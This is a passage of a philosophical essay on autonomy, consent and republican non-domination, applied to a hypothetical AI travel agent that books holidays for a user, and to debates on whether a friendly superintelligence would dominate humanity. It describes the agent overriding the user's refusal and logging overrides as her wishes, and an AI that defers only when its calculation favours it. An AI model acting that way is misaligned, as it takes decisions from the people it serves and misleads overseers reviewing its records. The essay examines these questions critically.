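In reply, Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 but rejects the move to step 5. He uses an analogy from chemistry. Suppose several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a soluble substance has the same effect on an organism whichever structure it has. The best explanation of the effect is then that the substance is soluble, even though its structure makes it so. Similarly, the patient might have consented out of fear, out of obedience to doctors, or because she had a philosophy paper to finish. If the doctors may treat her in all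 of these cases, but not if she would have refused, then what matters is that she would have consented, whatever her reasons.

This reply works less well when the claim is about what the person would have agreed to if she had been rational. Asking what a rational Alice would choose already means asking which reasons are good, so her hypothetical consent adds little to those reasons. This is a problem for agents that rely on idealized preferences. Rob can claim that Alice, as she is, would have agreed to Porto if the fare alert had woken her. But if it claims that she would have agreed to Madeira if she had been thinking properly, most of the justification comes from Rob's opinion about proper thinking.

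### The unconscious Christian Scientist

This shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. To show that it does, Enoch adds a second unconscious patient who needs the same transfusion and has just as much to live for, but who is a Christian Scientist and firmly opposes transfusions on religious grounds. Neither patient has consented or refused, even in an advance directive, which would count as an actual decision. Still, giving blood to the second patient seems more troubling. Enoch is unsure whether this settles what the doctors may do, but he is confident that the two cases differ morally. The obvious way to describe the difference is that the first patient would have consented and the second would not.

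That description is incomplete. A man who is terrified of needles would also have refused if he had been awake, yet Enoch thinks the doctors may treat him while he is unconscious. The difference is that the Christian Scientist identifies with her faith, while the man may see his fear as something he would like to be rid of. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's terms, she has a higher-order desire (a desire about her own desires) that supports her refusal. She wants to be someone who refuses. Enoch thinks it would be worse to hide the transfusion from her than from him even if both would be terribly upset to find out, so he doesn't think the difference is only that she would be more upset afterwards.

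In her case, the doctors would violate non-alienation, the fit between her life and her deep commitments. Other people can protect that fit for someone who is unable to, and what that person would have agreed to is a good guide to how.

The guide isn't perfect. Enoch imagines a weak-willed Christian Scientist who believes as firmly as anyone but would panic and ask for a blood transfusion if he were awake and close to death. Enoch suggests that his commitments, which count against the transfusion, and his hypothetical consent, which counts for it, both have some weight. Rob would face smaller versions of this problem all the time. Suppose that Alice has resolved to stop flying because of the climate, but would say yes if Rob offered her a cheap flight on a gloomy day. Even if Rob knew both her answer and her commitments perfectly, they would favour different holidays, and he would still have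 to choose between them.

### The salt and the final say

Enoch uses a more trivial example to show the other reason that consent matters. He imagines that his daughter, who worries about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. He appreciates her concern, but tells her that he understands the risks, that it is his body and his life, and that he would like the salt, please. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy. He has no deep commitments about salt for her to threaten, but she takes away his final say over something that is his to decide. Enoch calls this final say sovereignty.

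Only sovereignty is at stake in the salt case. Enoch (2024), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, describes a different dinner, where the two values conflict. He is on a diet he believes in, but he gives in to a dessert, and his son takes the plate away. The son brings Enoch's behaviour closer to Enoch's own commitments by overruling him.

What a person would have chosen can sometimes satisfy the demand for non-alienation. It cannot satisfy the demand for sovereignty, because if a decision is mine and I have made it, what I would have decided under other conditions is beside the point. With both values in hand, Enoch can explain why the patients seem to differ:

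| Patient | Is the final say at stake? | Are deep commitments at stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, afraid of needles, refuses | Yes | No |
| Awake, Christian Scientist, refuses | Yes | Yes |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | Not in the same way | No |
| Unconscious, Christian Scientist | Not in the same way | Yes |

In some areas sovereignty matters far more than anything else. If someone has refused sex, it is impermissible even if they would have agreed under other conditions. In politics, Enoch points out that a dictatorship is still a dictatorship even if its laws fit everyone's deep commitments.

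### An accurate agent and a person who is awake

Rob can do a lot for Alice's non-alienation, perhaps more than she would do herself. If she has promised herself to see more of her father but tends to choose beach holidays, Rob can book the train to her father's town. But predicting her preferences accurately doesn't entitle Rob to the final say. Alice isn't unconscious, and Rob can usually phone her, so if he never asks, he treats her as if she were unable to answer. Even if she is asleep when the fare to Porto drops at two in the morning, only some money is at stake, not her life, and he can ask her when she wakes in a few hours.

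It doesn't follow that Rob has to ask every time. A daughter who passes her father the salt before he asks, because she knows he wants it, has done nothing wrong. In the example, she violates his autonomy when he has insisted and she still refuses to pass it. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) describes sovereignty over a matter as having the last word on it. If Rob books a hotel without asking and Alice can cancel it for free at breakfast, she still has the last word. Sovereignty therefore rules out reinterpretation, because Alice has actually refused in that case, but it counts against pre-emption only to the extent that she can't easily undo what Rob has done.

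Being able to press a cancel button without penalty may still not be enough for full autonomy. Enoch's paper discusses nudging, which means steering people's choices without forbidding any option or making it burdensome. In his example, he keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon, so a cafeteria owner puts the bacon where he is less likely to notice it. He could still take it, so he keeps the final say (sovereignty), and he doesn't take it, so his life still fits his commitments (non-alienation). But he stayed true to those commitments because of where the owner put the bacon, not because he decided to. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke. He concludes that full autonomy requires a person's life to fit their commitments *because* they had the final say.

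His idea extends easily to software, though he isn't writing about it. Suppose that Alice can cancel any booking but never does, and that every trip suits her. If someone asks why she spent June in Porto, the best answer is that Rob worked out she would like it. That explanation doesn't include any decision of hers, so by this standard she isn't fully autonomous, even with an infallible agent and a working veto.

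It is hard to say how far short this falls. Enoch admits that "because" can't just mean "caused by", since the position of the bacon affects what people eat even if the owner put it there without thinking about it. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree and doesn't claim that every nudge is wrong. If Alice told Rob to sort out June for her, her instruction is part of the explanation. That gives delegation an advantage over inference, even when both lead to the same hotel.

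### Why anyone would want to choose

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon lists several reasons for wanting outcomes to depend on one's own choices in *The Significance of Choice*, his 1986 Tanner Lectures. One reason is instrumental. If he orders from a restaurant menu himself, he is likely to get something he wants. The strength of this reason depends on the alternatives. In an exotic restaurant, he may eat better if his more sophisticated friends order for him. Rob is an extreme case of such a friend. If choice had only instrumental value, an infallible Rob would make it worthless.

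Choice can also have what Scanlon calls demonstrative value. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would choose better, because he wants it to reflect his feelings about her and the thought he has given to the occasion. For similar reasons, he wants to pick the pictures for his walls and write his own lectures, even if an art expert or a talented graduate student would do it better.

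Suppose Alice wants to send her parents away for their fortieth wedding anniversary, and Rob books the guesthouse she would have found after three evenings of looking. Her parents get the same room, but Alice hasn't spent three evenings thinking about them. Rob can't fix this by predicting better, because her choosing is part of what would have made it a good present. Her choosing therefore has intrinsic value here, as a part of something valuable. Rob could give her parents the pleasure of thinking she chose the room by letting them believe she did, but I doubt many daughters would be content with that, which suggests that the value of her choosing doesn't lie in her parents' pleasure.

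The demonstrative value of a choice can be negative too. Scanlon might prefer not to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, so that nobody can read the result as his judgment of either person.

Finally, a choice can have symbolic value. Where people normally decide something for themselves, taking the decision away from someone suggests that they aren't competent to make it. Scanlon might therefore order his own dinner, and eat worse, to avoid publicly admitting how little he knows about food. This value depends on whether other people make the same choice for themselves. If Alice's employer lets Rob book travel only for staff who have missed trains, it is humiliating to be one of them, but it wouldn't be if Rob booked for everyone. This reason for wanting to choose may therefore weaken as such agents become common.

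These reasons vary from one choice to another and sometimes favour leaving the decision to someone else, so they don't establish sovereignty. But they do help to judge when an agent may override people for their own good. Scanlon thinks that paternalistic laws are likely to seem justified when people who make a certain choice risk a very serious loss, when choosing for themselves protects them poorly against it, when they lose little demonstrative value, and when the tendency to choose badly is so common that the law doesn't mark out any group as inferior. Rob's decision to book Madeira after Alice has refused meets none of these conditions. Alice risks one dull week, she is a decent judge of what she likes, people express a good deal about themselves in their holidays, and Rob has singled her out.

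### When deciding for oneself counts for more than deciding well

The case for delegation relied on Joseph Raz's theory of authority, but that theory also limits the case. Under the "service conception" he set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revisited in a 2006 article, an authority is legitimate only if it helps the people it directs act better on the reasons they already have. For example, a ship's captain in an unfamiliar harbour does better to follow the pilot. If this were the whole theory, an infallible Rob would have authority over all of Alice's travel and most of her life.

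Raz adds the independence condition, which requires that getting the answer right matter more than deciding for oneself. When Alice takes the nine o'clock train to a meeting, she mainly needs to arrive, and it hardly matters who picked the train. But when she chooses whom to marry, deciding for herself matters more, so Rob would have no authority to decide even if it could predict with certainty which of her friends would make her happiest. Better predictions help Rob meet the requirement that Alice do better by following it, but they don't show that doing better matters more than deciding for herself.

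Raz was thinking of authorities that tell people what to do, whereas Rob usually just does things. If anything, this difference strengthens the point, because Alice could ignore an instruction but may not be able to ignore a booking. A weakness of the condition is that it doesn't specify when deciding for oneself matters more, only that it sometimes does, so two people who accept it could disagree widely about which decisions qualify.

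### Berlin and the real self

Rob might respond that it didn't override anyone when it booked Madeira, because the real Alice wants to go and Rob obeyed her.

Isaiah Berlin attacked this kind of reasoning in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". He was criticizing political theories that divide a person into an everyday self and a "real" or higher self, and then let a state or a party speak for the higher one. He objected to the claim that people coerced for their own good have really willed it, and so have not been coerced. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if they were different with what they do choose. He did not claim that coercing people for their own good is never justified.

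If Rob admits that it went against Alice's wishes because it thought she would enjoy the trip, she can argue with its reasons, and anyone who inspects its records can count how often it does this. But if Rob records the trip as something she wanted, inspectors will see a satisfied preference instead of a refusal, and each time Rob overrides her, it will appear to be serving her better.

The man on the bridge is an obvious difficulty for Berlin. The stranger who holds him back also acts on what the man would choose if he were different, in this case better informed, and hardly anyone calls that monstrous. But the stranger doesn't have to pretend that the man agreed. He can say that he stopped him and explain why, and after that he has no reason to keep holding him. If the man hears about the bridge and still wants to cross, the stranger needs some other justification for stopping him. Similarly,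 when Rob suspects a mistake, it can tell Alice that she seems tired and ask again next week.

Sovereignty protects Enoch's own account from Berlin's objection, though the account may look vulnerable because "deep commitments" sound a lot like a real self. Enoch allows that we might sometimes act against what people say for the sake of their deep commitments, but not that we would then be respecting their final say. He also warns that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments. An assistant that has read all of Alice's mail is arguably better placed than any state to diagnose hers, so the temptation to rely on such a diagnosis is stronger.

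### A Kantian assistant

In *Humanity Compatible*, the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright (2023) proposes building part of this view into the machine. Like the assistance game, her proposal starts with a machine that is unsure what people want, but she thinks the machine should model people as autonomous agents in Immanuel Kant's sense rather than as sets of preferences to satisfy. Kant held that people can choose their own ends and act on moral reasons as well as inclinations, and that this capacity is the basis of their rights.

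Wright gives the example of a person who refuses a medical treatment because they fear the pain, although it would be good for them overall. She argues that a system that models people as satisfying preferences can only interpret the refusal as a mistake that better information would correct. It may then conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment and force or manipulate them into having it. If the patient strongly objects to manipulation, it will at best treat them like a child who won't take medicine. The Kantian assistant sees someone who knows they ought to have the treatment but is giving in to fear. It assumes that they want to be happy and that the treatment would help, but not that they have chosen it. It puts respecting their will ahead of helping them with the fear.

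The criticism fits the simpler models better than the whole approach. A model that assumes people choose slightly unreliably does treat a harmful refusal as noise, but a richer one could count the dread of pain as something the patient cares about, and then the refusal need not be a mistake. Wright also gives the assistant an order of priorities but no method for inferring from behaviour what a person has willed, which is the hard part for an engineer. The order of priorities is still of some use without that method, because an assistant following it would treat a refusal as a decision before treating it as data.

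Enoch would not put it in Kantian terms, and the two views could lead to different decisions in practice. He gives the example of a patient who refuses a transfusion because he fears needles, but does not stand by that fear. Enoch thinks it might be permissible to give the man the transfusion even while he is awake and refusing, though Enoch isn't sure. An assistant that always put a person's expressed will first would have to let the man refuse.

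### When a decision needs interpreting

Respecting a decision doesn't always mean carrying it out to the letter. Enoch discusses a composer who seems to have written a wrong note in her score. A performer who corrects the note arguably respects her sovereignty, because she never decided to write the wrong one. So respecting sovereignty can require guessing what a person had in mind, which seems to allow the inferences that sovereignty was supposed to rule out.

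Most instructions to an assistant need this kind of guesswork. If Alice asks for a room in Naples "until 31 September", Rob has to decide whether she means the last day of September or the first of October. He doesn't disrespect her by choosing one, because the date she gave doesn't exist. But the composer example also suggests a limit to interpretation. If the composer is present and insists that the note is right, we can try to persuade her, and we might even change the score for the sake of the music, but we can't claim to be respecting her sovereignty if we do change it. Similarly, Rob's reading of an instruction counts as an interpretation only while Alice is free to correct it, and it becomes a reinterpretation if he carries on after she has corrected it.

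### Which decisions are a person's own

The view also needs an account of which decisions belong to whom, and people disagree about this. Scanlon notes that some drivers feel a fine for not wearing a seat belt, or even a brief buzzer, takes something significant from them, while he regards the loss as trivial. He says that moral argument relies on rough standards that not everyone shares, such as that it is very important to choose what one wears and whom one lives with, and much less important to choose these things for other people. By such standards, it is probably very important to choose one's own holidays but not one's seat on a train, though a passenger who gets sick facing backwards might disagree about the seat.

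Letting Alice tell Rob which decisions she wants to keep would work better than a fixed list, but it gives her another choice to make. Scanlon notes that people also differ in how much they value having the choice whether to have a choice. Some would find a long form about their own boundaries more of a burden than the bookings. Alice also can't settle by herself which decisions are hers when Ben is coming too.

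### Whether sovereignty stands on its own

Whether Alice loses anything when an infallible Rob decides for her depends mostly on a question that Enoch left open in 2017. Perhaps only non-alienation matters fundamentally, and sovereignty matters because people who have the final say usually end up living closer to their commitments. If so, there would be no reason to care about Alice's final say when Rob always followed her commitments, and this view would imply, as the instrumental one does, that she has lost nothing. Enoch (2022) discusses the relation between the two at greater length in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, and in the paper on nudging he maintains that we can't drop either without losing part of what we mean by autonomy. The philosopher Mikhail Valdman has argued that something close to sovereignty has no value.

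The best evidence for this view is the example of the son who takes away his father's dessert. The son is acting on his father's own commitments, but the father still has a complaint. He agrees that he would be better off without the dessert, so he can't be complaining that his son has made a mistake. This is a reply to a sceptic, who could say that the father objects out of habit because most people who take our food away are wrong about what we want.

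A different explanation is that the father is deeply committed to running his own life. In that case the son has alienated him after all, and the father's complaint resembles that of the colleague who would gladly lend a book but resents anyone who borrows it without asking. Rob would then owe the final say only to people who care about having it. The dictatorship is harder to explain this way. Suppose its subjects approve of every law and don't mind having no say. They still live under a dictatorship, and Philip Pettit would add that they are unfree, because they have no control over what the dictator could do to them.

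## The view that freedom requires the power to contest

The dictator's contented subjects approve of their laws, and nobody forces them to act against their commitments. Philip Pettit, the Irish philosopher who did most to revive republican political thought, would still call them unfree. In this tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, the opposite of a free person is a slave. A slave with a good-natured master may have an easy life, but he is still a slave because his master could interfere with him at any time without anyone's permission. Enoch's sovereignty is about who settles a particular matter, whereas Pettit is concerned with what one party could do to another, even when there is no matter to settle.

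### What domination is

According to Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

Interfering with someone means making their choices worse, more or less on purpose, by force, threats, manipulation or taking options away. The capacity to interfere is enough for domination. Rob holds Alice's passwords and credit card, so it could cancel her train to her father's town, and that capacity counts even if Rob would never use it. But the capacity has to be ready for use. Strangers who could stop Alice only if they first found one another and organised do not yet dominate her.

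The phrase "in certain choices" limits domination to particular areas of life. An employer may dominate his staff at work but have no power over whom they marry. Rob could likewise dominate only Alice's travel.

The word "arbitrary" is the most likely to mislead, because it suggests caprice. Pettit calls a power arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people affected, as those people themselves judge them. The relative who sends Alice to Brighton for the sea air acts on his own idea of her good, while Rob acts on hers and may track her interests more closely than any government has tracked a citizen's. But nothing forces Rob to do so, and if the company that runs Rob changed Rob's aims in an overnight update, Alice could not hold it to the old ones. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit instead writes of "uncontrolled" interference, meaning interference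 that the person affected does not control, which is less likely to mislead.

A kind master therefore still dominates. Pettit compares the master's subject to a horse whose rider lets it go where it pleases but still holds the reins. Pettit also uses the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where Torvald dotes on his wife Nora and lets her do nearly anything she likes. The law of the time gave Torvald the power to stop her, so she could do as she liked only as long as he was willing to let her.

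### Contesting a decision

Republicans accept the need for a state, and every state taxes and fines people against their wishes. Pettit therefore has to explain how a power can interfere without dominating. He argues that a decision is not arbitrary when the people it affects can "more or less effectively contest" it if they find that it does not answer to their interests or ideas. The traditional answer is consent, but no state could get every citizen's actual consent to every law, and almost any regime can claim implied consent.

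The important word is "effectively". In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) describes power that meets this standard as "hostage to reason" and explains that this involves two requirements. A government has to justify what it does in terms its citizens accept, and something has to check its power if they remain unconvinced. A complaints department that replies politely but has no power meets only the first requirement.

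A resident can contest a planning decision, get a fair hearing and still lose. Similarly, when Ben is coming too, Alice may be entitled to a say in the choice of hotel but not to a veto. But if the booking affects only her, it is hard to see how she could contest it effectively without being able to stop or undo it.

This requirement is less demanding than consent in one way, because Rob does not have to ask before every booking as long as Alice can find out what it has done, object, and have her objection take effect. It is more demanding in another way, because it is not met if Alice cannot stop Rob, even in a year when Rob books nothing.

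### Wanting less and pleasing the powerful

The horse and the marriage only illustrate the view. Pettit argues for it in "The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference" (2011), against Isaiah Berlin, who thought that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them.

Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free in a choice if nobody blocks the option he prefers, so a locked tennis court is no obstacle to a man until he wants to play. Isaiah Berlin saw that this would let a prisoner free himself by learning to like his cell. He concluded that freedom depends on how many options are open to a person, including options he doesn't want.

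Pettit agrees, and then asks about the doorkeeper. Suppose the doors are open only because a doorkeeper with the power to lock them happens to be in a good mood. Berlin has to count them as open. But then a person facing a locked door could free himself by flattering the doorkeeper until he unlocked it. If people cannot make themselves free by adapting to their situation, Pettit argues, they cannot do it by ingratiating themselves with whoever controls it either. Berlin's reason for leaving Hobbes's view behind is therefore also a reason for leaving his own. The three views apply to Alice as follows:

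| View | Alice is free to choose between Porto and Madeira if | How she could become free too cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | nobody blocks the one she prefers | by coming to prefer the other one |
| Berlin | nobody blocks either | by keeping Rob well disposed to her |
| Pettit | nobody has the uncontrolled power to block either | by neither of these means |

Shaping is adaptation that somebody else carries out. When Rob gets Alice to like chain hotels, she ends up with the hotels she prefers, and by Hobbes's standard she is free. People already do something like ingratiation with software when they click on things they don't care about to "train" a recommender system. Alice might give every stay five stars because she suspects Rob takes fewer liberties with satisfied customers.

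The parallel isn't perfect, because a prisoner who learns to like his cell is still locked in, while one who charms the guard can walk out. A defender of Berlin can say that the second prisoner has gained some freedom, even though he had to flatter the guard to get it. Pettit has to reply that the guard can lock the door again. That reply is convincing while the guard is at his post, but much less convincing once he has gone home and left the prisoner with the key.

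### Getting what one would choose

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has a theory of freedom that is more favourable to Rob. In writings from the 1980s onwards, he distinguishes effective power from procedural control. A person has effective power over a matter if things go as they would choose, whoever makes the decisions, and procedural control if they make the decisions themselves. Sen thinks that theorists of liberty have paid too much attention to control. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he argues that people in a district where public health measures have eliminated malaria can live as they would choose, though they did not carry out the measures themselves. He counts this as a gain in freedom as well as in health.

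Rob gives Alice a great deal of effective power. Her holidays go as she would choose, though she exercises little direct control over them. On this account, she may be freer than a woman who books everything herself but often ends up in the wrong place because she misreads timetables.

Pettit's answer, "Capability and Freedom" (2001), largely defends Sen but adds two conditions. For a person to be free in a choice, their preference must decide the outcome whatever it is, so that they would have got the other option had they preferred it. Their preference must also do this without depending on anyone's favour. The infallible Rob meets the first condition, because it would have booked Madeira if Alice had wanted to go there. It fails the second, because her preference decides the outcome only as long as Rob lets it.

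Sen does not accept that only the second condition matters. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help. In the first case, nobody helps her. In the second, volunteers or a local social security scheme always provide helpers, so she goes out whenever she likes. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen's own approach, which is based on what people are able to do, separates the first case from the other two. The republican approach separates the third case from the first two, because even the volunteers' help depends on their goodwill. Sen thinks both distinctions matter and sees no need for a single idea of freedom to capture both.

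He seems right about this. It would be perverse to tell a woman who can go out every day, thanks to volunteers, that she is exactly as unfree as when she was housebound. But Pettit's point still stands, since she would probably notice, when she felt like being rude to her helpers, that volunteers, unlike staff, don't have to come back.

### A friendly superintelligence

The most powerful version of Rob is an AI system far more intelligent than any human. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, remarked in 1970 that if computers got control we would survive at their sufferance, and that with luck "they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have since studied how to make such a system friendly, so that it would serve human interests or at least take account of them. Sparrow argues that friendliness would not solve the problem, because a friendly superintelligence would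 still have the power to interfere in people's choices without regard to their interests. Even though it would not use that power, it would be like a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good but still rules over them as a dictator.

Sparrow argues that a system that asked people first would satisfy only the first half of "hostage to reason". It would consult people, listen to their deliberations and carry out their decisions, like the executive branch of a government with the legislature left to humans. Sparrow grants that this idea has some merit, since people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But the final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a system could outwit any attempt to limit its power. It would consult people by choice, and they could do nothing if it stopped.

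The same objection applies to the machine in the off-switch game, which defers to the human when its own calculation favours deferring. Neth and others have asked how often it does. To a republican, it would hardly matter even if the calculation always favoured deferring, because the human's power to say no would still depend on the machine's estimate of whether her answer was worth having. A republican would care whether she could stop the machine after it had decided not to defer.

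Some researchers hope for a guarantee that the system would never want to act against human interests. Sparrow admits that such a guarantee pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree if the system could harm them *should* it want to. In his view, their freedom requires a system that could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and is unsure that a system with one would count as an agent. Fixing the system's motives would also fix its idea of human interests, and people's own idea might later diverge from it.

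Another argument uses Pettit's "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, because nobody holds uncontrolled power over anyone else. Sparrow thinks people living with a superintelligence would fail this test and would have reason to pander to the AI, as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. People would also find it harder to plan while wondering how the superintelligence would react.

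Sparrow says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence is likely. His argument depends on a system that nobody can overrule, so it doesn't apply to a travel assistant that Alice can delete, though it applies more as an assistant becomes harder to dismiss.

### Whether the right master would be so bad

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow by asking whether domination by a friendly superintelligence would really be a bad outcome. This matters because people deciding whether to build one need to know how good the best case is. If the best thing that could happen on a flight were a hijacking that everyone survived, nobody would need to know the odds before refusing to board. Luck breaks Sparrow's argument into three premises and a conclusion:

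1. Freedom is something people should want.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to live without a dominator.
3. If people should want no dominator, they should want no friendly superintelligence either, because it would be one.
4. People should therefore hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.

He then puts God in the place of the AI. To avoid relying on any one religion, he uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Each of Sparrow's reasons also applies to God. God's goodness does not give people control over what God does. God could consult everyone before flooding the world, but they still could not overthrow God if they disliked the decision. Nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. A perfectly good God cannot want to do evil, but most people don't conclude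 from this that God is not an agent, so a similar limit need not prevent an AI from being one.

Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to resist this conclusion, including some who don't believe in God but would be glad to be wrong. He adds that Pettit wondered in 1997 whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described.

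Resisting the conclusion requires rejecting one of the premises, and Luck proposes rejecting the first. He compares two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity develop technologies that transform it. People become decadent despite the system's efforts, grow afraid of the rest of the galaxy, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In one future, the system cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other, the system can act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second system is plainly better, even though it dominates humanity.

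Luck concludes that people should want to be *optimally* rather than maximally free. An optimal dominator would leave them as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to intervene when that was right. Intervention would need a strong justification. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, and right to stop one who burns the child with a cigarette. He cites parenting itself as an everyday precedent. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy, though parents should dominate them as little as they can. Luck takes from this only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children in this respect.

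In his reply, Luck concedes that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and reduce their freedom. He denies only that this would make its existence bad if it were the right kind of agent, and he says he isn't particularly confident that it would be that kind of agent. If he is right, an infallible Rob does reduce Alice's freedom, and the remaining question is whether she gets enough in return.

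The parallel with God will not persuade everyone; the philosopher Thomas Nagel has written that he hopes there is no God. The example of the two futures is harder to dismiss, but its force depends on harm to third parties. A republican can point out that the humans in the first future dominate or destroy everyone else, so a concern for non-domination already counts heavily against them. (The aliens the system rescues would presumably live at its mercy too, so the second future isn't free either.) Alice's preference not to walk in Madeira poses no similar threat to others. Wanting a power that can stop humanity from attacking the galaxy doesn't yet give someone a reason to want one that can overrule people about their own holidays.

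### Interference that will probably never happen

A more technical objection denies that domination is a separate kind of unfreedom. Ian Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer defend a "pure negative" conception, on which people are unfree only to the extent that others prevent them from acting. They agree with Pettit that wanting less does not in itself make a person freer. Carter and Kramer (2008) explain in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* that, for theorists like them, whether a person wants to do something is irrelevant to whether they are free to do it. They disagree with Pettit about power that nobody uses. Carter stresses that they were criticising the republican definition of freedom, not the republicans' political proposals, and says that the liberal definition already implies the judgements about unfreedom that republicans use against it.

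*Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes Carter's explanation that dominated people are less free, even if nobody interferes with them, because interference is always more probable for them than it would otherwise be. For example, if Alice has ten destinations to choose from, and there is one chance in a thousand that Rob would block whichever she picked, she can expect to have 10 × 0.999 = 9.99 of them open to her. Carter and Kramer also count combinations of options when they measure freedom. If Alice's employer lets her travel only while she is nice to him, she is free to go to Porto and free to tell him what she thinks of him, but she is not free to do both. Carter and Kramer can therefore explain what is wrong with having to please the powerful without a separate idea of domination.

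By this measure, an improbable interference barely reduces freedom, and one that will certainly never happen doesn't reduce it at all. Critics add that the republican standard is impossible to meet, because if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would ever be free. *Being Free, Feeling Free* reports their point that a rogue police officer, a mugger or a dictator with a nuclear bomb could interfere with anyone at any time, even in a society with good laws.

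Republicans can answer that domination comes in degrees, and that the law restrains the mugger in a way it did not restrain Torvald. A mugger who attacks Alice risks prison, and she can call the police. The critic will say that prison works by making muggings less likely, so freedom still depends on the probability of interference. For a republican, though, it matters why the interference is improbable. A law that Alice can invoke gives her some control over it, whereas somebody's good temper gives her none. The probability view also awkwardly implies that a slave whose master would certainly never interfere is freer than a citizen who runs the ordinary risk of a mugging.

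That result is hard to believe, but a defender of the view can question the disbelief. Every real master could lapse, and people who imagine a perfectly reliable one may still be reacting to the real kind. The thought experiment about an infallible Rob has the same weakness. It is also the hardest case for Carter's explanation, because he makes the empirical claim that domination raises the probability of constraint, and in this example it does not. Carter and Kramer should then say that Alice has lost no freedom, and Pettit should say that she has lost as much as she would have to a fallible Rob.

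Pettit faces a harder question if Alice approves of the arrangement. Harbour (2012), in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty*, argues that Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer leaves him with a dilemma, and one way out is to concede that domination doesn't limit a person's freedom if they regard it as in their own best interests. That would be a large concession in Rob's case, because Rob specialises in arrangements that people regard as in their best interests. Pettit can avoid it by insisting on the word "forced". Alice's approval shows that Rob now serves her interests as she sees them, but Rob would not have to change anything if she withdrew it. The drawback of this answer is that Alice may be unfree under an arrangement she has thought about carefully and likes.

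### Advisors with long memories

Present systems are not superintelligent, and it is doubtful whether many of them have a will of their own to impose, but the companies that own the software certainly do. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican view to advertising and social media algorithms, which can influence what people think and do without their noticing. It argues that these algorithms already threaten republican liberty because the people they influence have little power over them. The complaint is about a standing ability to steer people who have no effective way to object, even if each advertisement has little effect.

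A personal advisor seems to be the remedy, since it is supposed to work from its user's own values. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, Lang (2025) proposes that such an advisor reason together with its user. It would encourage her to take part in deliberating and deciding, and confront her with gaps between her stated values, the values she aspires to and her actions. Lang expects this "co-reasoning" to protect users from having their values hijacked.

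In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz (2025) objects that the two partners have very unequal power. He draws on the political theorist Judith Shklar, whose "liberalism of fear" puts preventing the worst abuses of power ahead of achieving the greatest good. Suppose Alice says she no longer cares about seeing the world. The advisor can answer that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, that her behaviour follows a stable pattern, and that today's remark is an outlier. Queloz says the advisor's perfect recall gives it an authority she may find hard to resist, even though it doesn't make the advisor right.

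Queloz proposes three political constraints. Preventing domination should take priority over helping users to become who they want to be. The public should be able to contest the norms by which advisors operate. And designers should recognise that some civic burdens are not personal matters, because an advisor that treats every difficulty as a question of self-improvement can hide injustice. If Alice is exhausted because her employer breaks the law on working hours, an advisor that responds with a well-chosen spa weekend treats her tiredness as something for her to manage, and makes her and her colleagues less likely to complain together.

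Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, accepts the first constraint and supports the second, with reservations about how much democratic control Queloz has in mind. He rejects the third, arguing that a user's politics depend on her own values and that an advisor that pushed Shklar's values on her would no longer be personalised. He also thinks that outsiders would have almost no way to influence a properly built advisor, since it would receive information only from its user once it was paired with her. Its makers would still choose some basic commitments, for example about logic, evidence and how people's values change, because no advisor could work without any.

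Lang accepts Queloz's description of the 132 occasions but sees nothing wrong with the result, because overwhelming evidence ought to be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives told Alice that she was not being herself, or if she found the same pattern in years of her own diaries, she should take it seriously.

That is a good answer about what Alice should believe, though the comparison makes the advisor seem a little more reliable than it is. Thirty friends can disagree with one another, and Alice can read the diary herself, whereas the advisor selects which occasions to bring up. When Alice first changes her mind, her new preference will also look like an outlier. But the republican objection is about power, and evidence doesn't settle that. If the advisor only advises, Alice can lose the argument and still stay at home, but if it also makes the bookings, she may end up going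 to Madeira.

Lang acknowledges that it would be hard to verify whether an advisor follows his blueprint or secretly serves someone else's values. This matters for Queloz's argument because users who cannot check, and could do nothing if they found out, depend on the company's honesty even when the company is honest.

### A power that need not be used

Pettit values the power to contest, as part of what it is to be free, rather than each act of objecting. Alice is no freer if she cancels every other hotel than if she cancels none. She may refuse a good trip for a silly reason, and one can hold this view without admiring the refusal. If she never objects, that does not show that something is wrong, provided that an objection would have worked.

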